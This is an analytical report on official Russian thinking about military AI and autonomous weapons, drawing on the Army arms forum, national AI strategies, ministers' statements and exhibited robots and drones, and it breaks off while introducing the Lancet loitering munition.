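# What Russia's Army forum reveals about official Russian thinking on military AI and autonomy

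## What was the Army forum, and what can an arms exhibition show about official thinking?

The "Army" International Military-Technical Forum was an arms exhibition that Russia's Defence Ministry held every year from 2015 to 2024 at Patriot Park, a military theme park in Kubinka, west of Moscow. Russian manufacturers displayed tanks, missiles, drones and robots, ministers and generals gave speeches, and foreign military delegations came to look and sometimes to buy. Officials also talked there about artificial intelligence, so the forum is an obvious source on Russian thinking about military AI. Its value as evidence depends on what happened there and whom it was meant to benefit.

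### Who ran it and who came

The forum had an exhibition, live demonstrations of vehicles and aircraft moving and firing, and a "business programme" of conferences and round tables. The forum's website, *International Military-Technical Forum ARMY*, lists some three dozen topics for exhibitors. AI is not a separate topic on the list, which starts with unmanned aircraft and robotic systems and later includes automated systems for commanding troops, the nuclear-weapons complex, railway machinery and sports equipment.

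The audience was as mixed as the topics, and the event served as a procurement fair, an export showroom and a patriotic day out. The Moscow Times' *Russia Showcases New Weaponry, Captured Western Arms at Flagship Military Forum*, an on-site account of the 2023 forum, describes a week-long event that began on 14 August with a speech by the defence minister and opened to the public for its last three days. Children climbed on a personnel carrier and learned to take mock firearms apart. Loudspeakers played stories of soldiers who had distinguished themselves in Ukraine. The ministry also showed captured Western vehicles, but only to people who had registered in advance. Officials counted 1,500 Russian enterprises and 85 foreign businesses, and the ministry claimed contracts worth more than 400 billion roubles (about $4.2 billion).

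Army-2024 was shorter and drew fewer firms. Its organisers counted 1,069 enterprises and organisations, with national displays from Belarus, Iran, India and China, and official delegations from 83 foreign states. The contracts grew, however. There were more than 16, worth 500 billion roubles in total, and they covered half a million pieces of equipment and over a million units of ammunition.

Counts of what was on display in 2024 conflict. The Army Forum website lists 21,322 samples of military and dual-use products (those with civilian and military uses), including 434 foreign-made military ones. Kyiv Post, a Ukrainian newspaper, reported more than 28,000 products, spread over about 160,000 square metres. The larger figure may come from an earlier year, since the Russian news site www1.ru (2025) attributes a count of over 28,000 exhibits to the organisers, but for "previous years". The lower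 figure is safer for 2024 because it is exact and the organisers published it after the event.

### How it ended

Until 2025 the ministry had never cancelled the forum, even during the coronavirus pandemic. It first shortened the forum in 2024, from seven days to three. According to The Moscow Times' *Власти третий год подряд не будут проводить ключевую выставку российских вооружений* (2026), the shorter programme was meant to emphasise business and the needs of the war in Ukraine. For 2025 the ministry planned to end general admission and let in only specialists.

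The ministry had scheduled that forum for 11–14 August 2025, but it never opened. The government's list of defence exhibitions for 2026 and 2027 came out on 14 July and included Army only under 2027, as Interfax's *Govt approves list of int'l defense exhibitions in Russia for 2026-2027* (2025) shows. Two days later the newspaper Izvestia, citing an unnamed source, reported that the 2025 forum would not take place. The business daily Kommersant then confirmed this with several sources in the defence industry. By then the event had disappeared from Patriot Park's calendar without explanation, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Quietly Cancels Flagship Arms Expo* (2025) recounts.

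In TASS's *Russia’s Army-2025 event rescheduled for a later time* (2025), published on 19 July, the organising company used the softer word "rescheduled" and named no new date. Army-2027, due in Kubinka in August of that year, remained on the list of planned exhibitions until 12 November 2026, when the government published an order removing it. Шафирко (2026), in *Форум "Армия-2027" исключен из плана выставок в России*, quotes the order, which also removes an international helicopter show.

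The ministry gave no reason in 2025, and the government gave none in 2026. The press has blamed Ukrainian drones. *Ukrainian Drones Reach Deep*, from the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, makes the link in its headline and reports that a long-range drone struck a target inside Patriot Park in May 2025. A volunteer at Army-2023 had already told The Moscow Times that security was tighter because of possible drone attacks. Russian officials do sometimes admit to security worries about other events. *Russia Cancels Navy Day Parade After Wave of Ukrainian Drone Attacks* (2025), in The Maritime Executive, reports that Vladimir Putin's spokesman cited "security reasons" when officials called off the St Petersburg parade in July 2025.

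Drones are a plausible explanation, but probably an incomplete one, since the Russian state later held other exhibitions around Moscow in 2026, including one at Patriot Park itself. A large open-air show may be harder to protect than a closed event, or manufacturers supplying the war may have had little time or stock to spare for exhibitions, but no official has confirmed either explanation.

### What took its place

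No single event has replaced the forum. The closest equivalent is the International Security Forum, first held on 26–29 May 2026 in the Moscow region by Russia's Security Council, which coordinates security policy under the president. The council's secretary, Sergei Shoigu, had opened Army-2023 as defence minister. TASS's *Russian defense achievements to be showcased at May 26-29 security forum* reports that he promised new products from the defence industry and captured Western hardware, both of which had also been shown at Kubinka. The guests were mostly officials. SCO (2026), a notice from the secretariat of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, lists delegations from 145 countries and international organisations, and 25 thematic sessions. Shoigu has since announced another forum for 2027, according to АиФ's *Шойгу* (2026).

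Rosoboronexport, the state arms exporter, filled more than 600 square metres there. Rostec's *ROSOBORONEXPORT to showcase new products of the Russian defence industry* (2026) lists the Lancet-E and the Kub-2E among the exporter's exhibits. Both are loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area, then dive into a target and explode.

Other pieces of the old forum have ended up in different places:

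- The Defence Ministry showed soldiers' own inventions, some with AI, at a training display in the Moscow region in July 2026. Its television channel covered the event in Звезда's *На выставке в Подмосковье бойцы показали новейшие дроны с ИИ* (2026).
- A technology congress scheduled for 8–10 September 2026 took over the Patriot Park exhibition centre, according to Звезда's *МТК-2026 объединит передовые технологии России на одной площадке* (2026). Российская газета's *МТК-2026* (2026) describes a plan to show civilian, military and dual-use products side by side. On the last of those days Степовой (2026), in *Нанять на РЭБоту*, reported on new drones and anti-drone equipment at an exhibition in the park.
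- Rosoboronexport announced unmanned boats for a naval show at Kronstadt in June, in Rostec's *Rosoboronexport to Present Latest Russian R&D Products for the Navy* (2026).
- The Foreign Ministry and the Roscongress foundation ran a forum on collective security in Moscow on 10–11 November, as Скорина (2026), in *Подведены итоги первого Международного форума ОДКБ*, reports. The exhibition planned for it included robotics and weapons.

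The government's 2025 list also included an arms exhibition at Kubinka for 2026, titled "Products from the leading enterprises of Russia's military industrial complex". It appeared to be the closest substitute for the Army forum, since it covered the same industry in the same town. It is unclear whether the exhibition took place.

This scattering makes Russian policy harder to follow. The Army forum brought the ministry's speeches, its conference agenda and the industry's products together year after year, so a reader could compare them. The newer events have different hosts and audiences, so a change in what is exhibited may only reflect who organised the event.

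### Speeches, programmes and prototypes

A minister's speech is the most official product of an exhibition, and it shows which priorities the ministry wants to publicise. Shoigu opened Army-2023 by declaring Western technology "far from flawless" and claiming that Russian industry had increased its capacity in certain areas. Meanwhile Oryx, a Dutch project that works from open sources, was finding more and more Soviet-era T-54, T-55 and T-62 tanks in Russian service, after heavy losses of modern ones. The speech is good evidence of what the leadership wanted Russians and foreign buyers to believe, but a poor guide to the state of the tank fleet. Statements about AI call for the same caution. When a minister calls AI a priority, he shows where he would like attention to go, but budgets, orders or doctrine are needed to establish whether money and troops followed.

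A conference programme is in some ways more useful, because the organisers had to choose which subjects to include. The programme of the first International Security Forum (2026) lists, for the morning of 26 May, a round table in the Defence Ministry's pavilion on supplying troops in the war, followed by one called "Improving Methods and Tactics of Using Unmanned Systems". This suggests that the organisers saw drones as a practical matter of tactics that deserved official time. The programme doesn't show what the speakers said, whether they disagreed, or whether anybody raised the question of machines choosing targets. Similarly, a session on AI at the Army forum shows that the ministry wanted the subject discussed, but not what, if anything, it concluded.

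Displays are the weakest evidence of policy, because many belong to firms with their own interests. At Army-2023, a company called Soliton showed a crude drone with a bomb marked "to Berlin" and "to London", beside a sign offering cheap delivery to Europe. Its founder readily explained the idea to a reporter. The display reflected his salesmanship and politics, and is not evidence of a Defence Ministry requirement. Exporters have their own motives too. Rosoboronexport described the drones on its 2026 stand as those most in demand on the world market, which is a claim about customers abroad.

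A prototype may also do less than its makers claim. The Quadriga, a vehicle at Army-2024 that carried a 120 mm mortar, was marketed as an unmanned ground vehicle. Kyiv Post noted that it had a seat on one side and no visible automatic loader, and concluded that a soldier would have to fire the mortar and that the vehicle only carried the weapon and its ammunition.

Some exhibits do reflect what is being used at the front. Army-2024 had a separate area for what the organisers called the "People's military-industrial complex", where 100 participants showed more than 250 exhibits of the kind that regions, civilian firms and volunteers were already sending to the front. An exhibit like this can be in daily use without any ministry programme behind it. At the July 2026 display, the deputy defence minister, Yunus-Bek Evkurov, said that troops and industry had produced more than 2,500 robots, drones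 and jamming devices on their own initiative, and that more than 2,000 of them were working on the line of contact. If he is right, practice at the front is running ahead of formal procurement, but these are an official's own figures and he offered no list to support them.

Contracts are better evidence than any of this, since a ministry that pays for a weapon presumably wants it. But the forum's organisers published only totals, and half a million pieces of "armament, military and special purpose equipment" could include many autonomous drones or none.

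### What "autonomous" means on a label

Sales brochures use "unmanned" and "autonomous" loosely, as the Quadriga shows. Autonomy here means a machine's ability to carry out a function, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person directing it at that moment. A machine can be autonomous in one function but not in another.

An armed drone with a camera and a warhead can have different degrees of autonomy. In the simplest version, an operator watches the video and steers the drone all the way into a truck. This version has almost no autonomy, and the attack fails if the enemy jams the radio link. A second version adds software that can follow an object in the picture. The operator finds the truck and marks it, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself, even if the link drops. The guidance is then autonomous, but a person still chooses the target. In a third version, the operator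 sends the drone to an area with instructions to attack military vehicles, and the software chooses one and dives. All three have the same airframe, camera and warhead, so a visitor walking past the stand could not tell which one was on display.

The Astra, an interceptor drone from the July 2026 display, sits in the middle of this range. Soldiers of Russia's 20th Army built it to bring down fixed-wing drones. According to Звезда, it takes off vertically and the operator sets the target. The system then flies to the target and chooses whether to ram it or set off a warhead nearby.

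Delegates at UN talks in Geneva use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, roughly like the last version of the drone above. States have no agreed definition, and Russia opposes binding limits. Much of the disagreement is over human control, meaning the role people keep in the use of a weapon. That role could range from setting limits beforehand to approving every strike. In the last version of the drone, someone still chose the area and the type of target, which one government could call human control while another argued that control ended at launch.

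The term "loitering munition" describes how a weapon flies, so it doesn't show how much the weapon does without an operator. Kyiv Post, for example, lists an Iranian quadcopter at Army-2024 as a loitering munition controlled by a single operator. Catalogue language can be just as ambiguous. In May 2026 Rosoboronexport exhibited the Citadel, an anti-aircraft gun for protecting fixed sites against drones. Rostec says it provides "automatic tracking and engagement" of small air targets, which could mean that the gun fires by itself at whatever its sensors detect, or that it aims by itself and a soldier decides when to fire.

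## What did Putin's 2017 remark and the national AI strategy commit Russia to?

Accounts of Russian AI policy usually begin with a remark that Vladimir Putin made to schoolchildren on 1 September 2017. The remark contained no plan, but Russia later set out plans, first in a national strategy of October 2019 and then in a series of decrees, programmes and ministerial orders, some of them secret.

### The remark of 1 September 2017

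Putin marked the first day of the school year with a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl, north-east of Moscow. Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) puts the expected online audience at more than a million schoolchildren, who watched videos about icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine. Sherwin (2017), in *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren*, suggested that with elections coming, the Kremlin may have wanted to show that it had not lost control of the young.

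Putin's opening remarks to the pupils were mostly about competition and did not mention AI. He said that some countries had far larger populations and others had better technology and administration, so Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies.

Later in the event, Putin called AI the future of all mankind, with "huge opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to foresee today", according to GantNews. He said that whoever took the lead in AI would become "the ruler of the world", but that it would be better if no single "pair of hands" gained a monopoly. IBTimes UK's *'The cause of World War 3'* quotes his promise that if Russia took the lead, it would share its know-how with the entire world, as it shares nuclear technology. The Associated Press (2017) also reported a prediction about wars between drones.

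Many people took Putin's remark as the announcement of an arms race. VOA (2017) reported that a "digital arms race" between the United States and Russia seemed to be accelerating, partly because of his comments. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Meyer (2017) was more careful than the headline of his article, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, and also quoted Putin's lines on monopoly and sharing.

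The full passage supports only part of the arms-race reading. Putin did describe AI as a contest with a winner, and he had just spent several minutes on foreign competitors. But he named no weapon, budget or date, and by saying "whoever" he made a forecast that could apply to any country. His offer to share AI also deserves some scepticism, because Russia exports nuclear reactors as a business, and sharing AI in the same way could mean selling it on Russian terms. He also had an obvious reason to dislike monopolies, since Russia was behind.

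### The strategy of October 2019

Russia made its actual commitments in Decree No. 490 of 10 October 2019, which approved a national AI strategy running to 2030. The strategy's origins were largely commercial. Putin had asked Sberbank, the country's largest bank, to compile proposals, and Bendett's *Sneak Preview* (2019) found that the bank's draft centred on science, academia and healthcare. The think tank Carnegie described the final strategy as largely corporate, with the internet firms Yandex and Mail.ru and the oil company Gazprom Neft involved.

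The national strategy, in CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm. Its results on specific tasks must be at least comparable to a person's. The strategy treats robotics and the control of unmanned vehicles as "related areas" that depend on AI. The definition would cover both a drone that recognises tanks and a program that reads X-rays.

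The strategy's goals are a better quality of life, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy with leading positions in AI worldwide. To reach them, it sets objectives for research, software, data, hardware, skilled staff and regulation. The targets are qualitative, some for 2024 and others for 2030. The decree placed firmer obligations on the government, which had to amend the national "Digital Economy" programme by 15 December 2019, draw up a federal AI project, report to the president every year and provide money in each draft budget up to 2030.

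The strategy barely mentions defence. Its list of goals has one phrase on national security, and its priority uses range from predicting equipment failures to choosing drug doses. One of its principles forbids using AI to intentionally harm people or organisations, which, read literally, would rule out an AI-guided missile. The drafters were probably thinking of civilian products, and the Defence Ministry's later purchases suggest that it does not regard the principle as a limit on weapons.

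### What the 2024 revision changed

In November 2023 Putin promised a much more ambitious strategy and said that the West must not gain a monopoly in AI, as Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) reports. GZERO Media expected it to focus on generative AI and large language models, with money for supercomputers and education. The revision followed in February 2024. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from a Washington think tank, sets out its numerical targets, including these:

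| Measure | Starting point | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop |
| Market for AI services, per year | 12 billion roubles (2022) | 60 billion roubles |
| Corporate investment in AI, per year | 123 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles |
| AI specialists graduating, per year | 3,048 (2022) | 15,500 |

These numbers make it possible to tell whether the government has failed. Its ambition also seems to have changed. The 2019 strategy aimed for leading positions worldwide. According to CSIS, the revised version names the United States and China as the leading players and concentrates on applications. CSIS takes this to mean that Russia will adapt models developed abroad for its own industry, security services and armed forces. This plan is more modest than Putin's promise suggested, but probably more realistic.

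### AI and drones in the wider policy documents

CSIS found that AI and unmanned systems are priorities at every level of Russian planning. At the top, a presidential decree of 7 May 2024 on national goals lists unmanned systems, autonomous vehicles and AI as critical technologies. The AI strategy and a strategy for unmanned aviation rank below it. Under the draft update of the aviation strategy, Russia would produce about 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and conduct research on swarm control and autonomous navigation. National projects set budgets and deadlines for these plans, and each project has an official who answers to the president.

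Most of these documents use civilian or dual-use language. CSIS nonetheless considers it highly likely that the investment will contribute to military capability, because Russia has a wartime economy and keeps its military programmes secret. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the investment will reach the army, or when.

The 2019 strategy dealt mainly with business and public services, but since 2025 the link to defence has become more explicit. At a meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission in April 2025, Putin called for "protected" Russian AI in automated command systems. In February 2026 he created a presidential commission on AI, whose members include the defence minister, the director of the FSB, the domestic security service, and representatives of firms such as Yandex. www1.ru (2026) reports that at a Kremlin meeting in April, Putin demanded that Russian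 developers build and train their basic models without relying on foreign algorithm libraries. TASS's *AI is a military technology, not a toy* (2025) quotes Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the parliamentary committee on information policy, calling AI "first and foremost" a military technology.

A draft AI law published in March 2026 would introduce risk categories, user rights and liability rules from September 2027, but it would exempt defence and security. If parliament passes it in that form, any Russian limits specific to military AI will have to come from the military's own rules.

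### The Defence Ministry's concept and its orders

The closest known thing to such rules is a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which the Defence Ministry adopted in 2022. Outsiders know of it mainly because Russian diplomats have cited it at the UN talks in Geneva. Diplomats have good reason to make it sound reassuring, so their account is better evidence of the position Russia defends abroad than of what a commander in Ukraine is allowed to do.

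The State Armament Programme, the ten-year plan for re-equipping the armed forces, is classified. In June 2025, Putin ordered that the new programme give AI a large role. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov outlined it that December, as reported in TASS's *Parameters of state armament program for 2027-2036 finalized*. High-priority systems will take almost half of the spending. These include unmanned and robotic systems, but also nuclear forces, satellites, air defence and electronic warfare, so the share for autonomous weapons could be large or very small.

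Belousov's statements have become more specific. At Army-2024 he named AI, robots and drones among the conditions for victory, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. Three weeks later, he mentioned AI as a way to improve the control of troops, according to TASS's *Belousov notes importance of new weapons, robotics in modern warfighting*. In December 2024 he proposed a new military branch for drones, according to Long War Journal's *Russia announces plans to form Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024).

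Belousov made the most concrete statement on 17 December 2025. He told the ministry's year-end meeting that deliveries of unmanned systems with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation had begun that year and would grow "exponentially" in 2026, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention*. The claim is about equipment reaching the troops, but it included no quantities, and "exponentially" means little without a starting figure. "Automatic target acquisition" also doesn't specify whether the operator or the software picks the target.

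Belousov returned to the subject in June 2026, telling military correspondents that AI in drones had two main uses: navigation, and recognising images and locking on to targets, as RIA Novosti's *Белоусов заявил о приоритетности проекта по внедрению ИИ в военную сферу* (2026) reports. According to a fuller quotation from the state news service Vesti, the ministry hopes to improve both by collecting data from its units. The units upload the data through a hardware and software system called DC, the ministry gathers it in a common store, and developers use it to train neural networks. Belousov also promised AI for air defence, with help from at least one civilian company. MercoPress' *Russia says it is developing AI-based air defense systems* (2026) lists this among seven projects due by the end of the year, with results expected in November.

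A year earlier, on 23 June 2025, Belousov had told graduates of military academies at a meeting with Putin that "behind every algorithm and machine, there is a human being", in TASS's translation. In context this was advice on leadership, since he went on to tell the new officers to manage their people well, keep discipline and take responsibility for results. He did not promise human control over weapons or set a rule about who must approve a strike.

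The newest statements, from November 2026, concern command more than drones. In Kommersant's *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»* (2026), Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin discussed Svod, a set of digital services that gives soldiers information about enemy aircraft, jamming and engineering works, and lets neighbouring units exchange target data. He said that all six Russian force groupings were using it "to one extent or another" by September, and stressed that it does not automate command.

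RIA Novosti gave the same interview a more dramatic headline, about combat trials of AI "for making decisions". Shcherbinin's quoted words are vaguer. He says that the ministry is introducing "such systems" and that some are in combat trials. The news site Infox describes them as tools for analysing the situation and supporting commanders' decisions. Tools of that kind would not decide on their own to attack, although a commander under pressure may accept whatever they recommend.

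### Why Russia wants military AI

Analysts have attributed Russia's interest in AI to its wish to count as a great power, its fear of falling behind, and its need to make up for weak conventional forces. These motives overlap, but they differ in how well they explain particular aspects of that interest.

Russia's desire for great-power status explains much of the rhetoric, including Putin's "ruler of the world" remark and the 2019 strategy's goal of leading positions worldwide. It explains the spending less well, because a government mainly seeking prestige would presumably try to build the most advanced models, and CSIS found that Russia is not seriously competing to do so.

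The fear of falling behind is easier to document. The 2019 strategy warns that Russia will lag economically and technologically without competitive AI, and says a few leading players are putting up barriers to everyone else. Carnegie noted that Russia had until then been almost the only large country without an AI strategy. By 2023 Putin also had a cultural worry, and the Associated Press quotes him complaining that systems trained on Western data reflect Western ethics and policies "to which we object". Shcherbinin raised the military risk of falling behind in November 2026, when he pointed out that NATO countries already use AI in combat systems.

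Since 2022, however, battlefield weakness has been the best explanation for what the ministry buys. Target lock and autonomous navigation, the two uses Belousov named, help a drone keep working under jamming. CSIS also traces the shift towards autonomy to electronic warfare, the loss of GPS and heavy losses of equipment. Belousov announced the air-defence project while Ukrainian drones were striking targets inside Russia. But the war gives Russia little reason to run the national AI programme's olympiads for schoolchildren, which make more sense as a response to long-term dependence on foreign technology.

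### Money, chips and people

War spending funds some of this work and leaves less money for the rest. Belousov said in December 2025 that direct war spending would reach 5.1% of GDP that year, or more than 11 trillion roubles (about $110 billion), according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia reveals war costs hit 80% of defense budget in rare admission* (2025). That is over 80% of the defence budget. Drones for the front presumably come out of this share, while long-term research has to compete for what remains. The civilian AI sector is tiny by comparison. The annual AI services market Russia hopes to have in 2030 equals about two days of war spending at the 2025 rate. Organisation is also slow, since the deadline for setting up the drone branch slipped again in December 2025.

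Computing power is another constraint. Russia's target of one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second, is nearly fourteen times its starting point. By the measure that AI chip makers use, about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 processors, a 2022 model, would supply it. By the stricter measure used in scientific computing, Russia would need many more chips. By either measure, the target is small compared with the capacity of the leading American companies' data centres, which helps to explain why Russia has settled for applying other people's models.

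Individual weapons need far less computing power, but they too depend on foreign parts. CSIS examined 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. American firms accounted for 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while China supplied less than 9% of all the components. Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) stresses a growing reliance on Chinese parts. Both could be true, since its example, the V2U strike drone, has a Chinese minicomputer and an American Nvidia module, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. Sanctions have evidently not stopped these parts from arriving, although they may have made them more expensive or harder to obtain reliably.

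Russia's AI software also depends on foreign work. CSIS found that Russian developers build on openly available models, including the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. This is a sensible way to save money, but it conflicts with Putin's demand for a fully domestic development cycle. Russia can keep running a model it has already downloaded, whatever the supplier does later, but it can't count on getting the next one.

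The shortage of skilled staff may be the hardest to fix by decree. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Adopts National Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2019 warning by Sergei Shilov, head of a Russian industry association, that the country struggled to keep talented young specialists. The 2019 strategy already called for competitive pay and for recruiting foreigners. The revised version calls for five times as many AI graduates a year as in 2022, and the draft drone strategy projects demand for nearly a million drone specialists by 2030, most of them operators and technicians. Private drone schools are helping, and according to CSIS, they update their courses faster than state institutions do. But they do more to increase the supply of pilots than of programmers who can write target-recognition software. Those programmers take years to train and can often find work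 abroad.

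## What did officials say and show about AI at the forum, and did the weapons match?

On 22 August 2017, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu tried out an AI weapon at the Army-2017 forum in Kubinka, ten days before Putin told schoolchildren that the leader in AI would rule the world. The weapon, a Kalashnikov gun module, could detect targets and take decisions, according to TASS's *Russian defense chief tests new neural network-based combat module* (2017). Over the next seven years, officials at the forum spoke more about AI, but most of the weapons on show were less autonomous than their makers claimed. One of them, the Lancet drone, became important in Ukraine with a person steering it. The evidence of Russian drones choosing their own targets dates from 2025 and later, after the last forum.

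### How the official message changed

In the early years, most claims about AI came from companies describing their own products, though the ministry was interested enough to co-chair a national event on AI development in 2018. At the 2021 forum, Lieutenant General Vasily Trushin, deputy chief of the General Staff, told reporters that AI had been a key item in the business programme, along with supercomputers and robotics. Interfax's *Army 2021 forum's business program focused on AI systems* (2021) also reports that the programme had 211 events and almost 12,000 participants, but not how many of those events dealt with AI.

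Army-2022 took place six months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Defence Ministry used it to announce a department for AI in weapons development. *ARMY-2022 Recap* (Bendett and Edmonds, 2022) explains that the ministry wanted to bring together AI projects scattered across its own departments, research institutes and arms companies. The department's head, Vasily Yelistratov, told Russian media that the "war of the future is a war of machines". He also said that training people remained essential.

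The ministry's purchases that week were less futuristic. It ordered more Orlan-10, Orlan-30, Eleron-3 and Orion drones, which were already flying over Ukraine. Russian analysts noticed fewer cutting-edge systems than in earlier years and more modernised versions of weapons the army needed immediately.

Shoigu's successor, Andrei Belousov, gave AI a more definite role when he opened Army-2024. According to The Moscow Times (2024), he listed four conditions for success in modern war: advanced weapons, trained personnel, an effective management system that uses AI, and new tactics with drones and robots. He thus linked AI to command and control, and treated drones as a matter of tactics. In the reported remarks, he did not call for weapons that pick their own targets.

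Putin's written greeting to the same forum also mentioned AI, but last in a list of priorities that began with modern gear and communications. Defence Connect's *Lancet-E munition, helicopters, robotic platforms debut at Russia's Army 2024 conference* (2024) reproduces the text. The list describes what small businesses, volunteers and the arms industry should work on together, so it is more an appeal for help with the war than a statement of military doctrine.

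### What Yelistratov claimed in 2024

Yelistratov made the boldest claims of Army-2024. He said soldiers had already tested and used the robots on every stand "without any exception" in Ukraine, and that developers had improved them in response to criticism, according to TASS's *Robots on display at Army 2024 arms show adapted to real warfare* (2024). The Russian Ministry of Defence published the same statement in *ARMY 2024 Forum shows robotics adapted to real combat conditions* (2024). Neither version specifies any units, tests or results.

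Yelistratov's claim may be true of many exhibits, especially those from volunteers and small workshops that were already supplying the front, but "without any exception" is harder to believe. The state corporation Rostec presented two ground robots, the Depesha and the Caracal, as premieres. Soldiers could have tried them beforehand, but the company's description doesn't mention any trials. The Grom, an unmanned combat aircraft from the drone maker Kronshtadt, was still in development, and CSIS found that the company had brought only an updated airframe. If "robotic systems" included aircraft, the Grom was an exception.

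He also said that Russia was ahead of the West in introducing AI in some areas. www1.ru's *Ministry of Defense* (2024) gives his examples of the "AI elements" that armoured vehicles receive during repairs: remotely controlled weapon modules, automatic target tracking and systems that help with driving. He didn't compare any of these with a Western equivalent. A remotely controlled gun doesn't need AI, since a soldier can aim it with a camera and a joystick. The list suggests that the ministry used "AI" loosely to mean automation of any kind.

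Yelistratov said that AI processes large amounts of information quickly and helps military personnel make decisions. This implies that people still decide, but it describes a benefit of AI and doesn't set a rule requiring human control.

His most credible remark was about jamming. He admitted that remote-controlled systems sometimes work poorly when the enemy uses electronic warfare, and said this was why engineers were using AI to make them autonomous. An official at an arms fair has little to gain from admitting such a weakness, and drones recovered in Ukraine support his explanation.

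### Ground robots

Visitors to Army-2016 could see the Uran-9, which looks like a small tank and carries a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. An operator drives it and fires its weapons by remote control, supposedly from up to three kilometres away. Its designers hoped to make it more autonomous later.

The army tried it in Syria, and in April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at one of the ministry's own institutes, described the results at a conference. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, lists the failures:

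- Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away.
- They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.
- The cannon fired late or not at all, and could fire only when the vehicle was standing still.
- The sensors could identify targets no more than two kilometres away.

Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) gives a control range of only 33 to 54 metres near high-rise buildings. Bendett's figure is probably more reliable because he quotes the presentation. He also points out an earlier sign of the trouble in the published test footage, where the robot fired its machine gun on the move but its cannon only when stationary.

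Anisimov concluded that robots of this kind would not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. The military accepted the Uran-9 anyway. In January 2019 the head of Kalashnikov said the first production batch was nearly finished (Military Periscope, 2019). The ministry bought some in 2021 and showed them briefly in an exercise that year. Modern War Institute's *Bureaucrat's Gambit* (2023) notes that there was still no sign of them in Ukraine a year into the full-scale war. The ground robots Russia did send were mainly remote-controlled mine-clearing machines.

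The Marker was a more serious attempt at autonomy. The Advanced Research Foundation, a state body similar to the American defence research agency DARPA, developed it with a robotics company as a test bed for computer vision, navigation and group control. Of the two Markers at Army-2020, one stood still and the other demonstrated "elements of autonomous movement", according to Army Technology's *Marker Anti-Tank UGV*. This modest claim was apparently fair, because in December 2021 a group of four Markers completed a set route in the Chelyabinsk region.

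Larger claims came later from a politician, Dmitry Rogozin, the former head of Russia's space agency. In February 2023 he announced that several Markers had reached the Donbas in eastern Ukraine. He promised to load them with images of enemy targets and fit them with anti-tank weapons, possibly to fight American Abrams and German Leopard tanks. Only about five Markers existed. The Modern War Institute could not tell whether a soldier would drive the robot remotely, whether it would drive itself while a soldier chose the target, or whether it would also choose targets, with a soldier making the final decision.

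There is little evidence that the Marker ever fought. Army Recognition's *Russian Army Deploys Marker Drones for the First Time in Ukraine* reports that it took part in an attack on the village of Berdychi, armed with an AGS-17 grenade launcher. But the article gives the launcher's calibre as 40 mm instead of 30 mm, so it may also have misidentified the robot.

At Army-2022, a little-known firm called Machine Intellect showed the M-81, a four-legged robot covered in black cloth with an anti-tank rocket launcher strapped to it. The firm said the robot could aim and shoot, carry weapons, designate targets and stand guard. In the demonstration, it walked, lay down and spun round.

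Journalists soon recognised the M-81 as the Go1, a Chinese companion robot sold for $2,700. The Insider's *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog* (2022) found that the Go1 could carry about three kilograms, coped badly with mud and wet ground, and had a flaw that let hackers immobilise it with a cheap gadget. The firm exhibiting the M-81 had existed only since April 2022. Its developers had not commented on the resemblance when The Moscow Times published *Russian RPG-Armed Robot Dog Revealed to Be Chinese Home Bot* (2022). The robot's presence at the forum shows how little the organisers checked, though it is unclear whether the M-81 ever left the exhibition circuit.

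### The gun that could decide

Kalashnikov made the strongest claim of autonomy about the module that Shoigu tried in 2017. In July that year the company called it "fully automated" and said its neural network could identify targets and make decisions, according to TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence* (2017). A neural network is a program that learns from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. At the forum the marketing director, Vladimir Dmitriev, said the network would recognise a potential target and then decide how to act. The Truth About Guns, an American firearms blog, quotes the company as saying that the module could work under remote control "or independently".

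If this was accurate, Russia was showing a gun that could choose and shoot people without an operator two years before it had an AI strategy. But the company offered little proof. Its director general, Alexei Krivoruchko, said it could not "demonstrate openly everything" and assured TASS that the technology worked. He hoped to start serial production in 2018, according to Defense Mirror's *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies* (2017).

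It is unclear whether production ever began. Krivoruchko, who had promised the module, moved to the Defence Ministry and was announcing its contracts as a deputy minister at Army-2022, as The National Interest's *ARMY 2022* (2022) shows. He was therefore well placed to buy the module. Yet the features Yelistratov listed for armoured vehicles in 2024, a remotely controlled weapon and automatic tracking, were more modest than those Kalashnikov had advertised seven years earlier.

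### The Lancet

Kalashnikov's subsidiary ZALA Aero unveiled the Lancet, a loitering munition, at Army-2019. The larger version weighed 12 kilograms, carried a three-kilogram payload and could fly for 40 minutes. Russian Aviation's *Kalashnikov presented precision UAV weapon system ZALA LANCET* (2019) describes the Lancet as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target".

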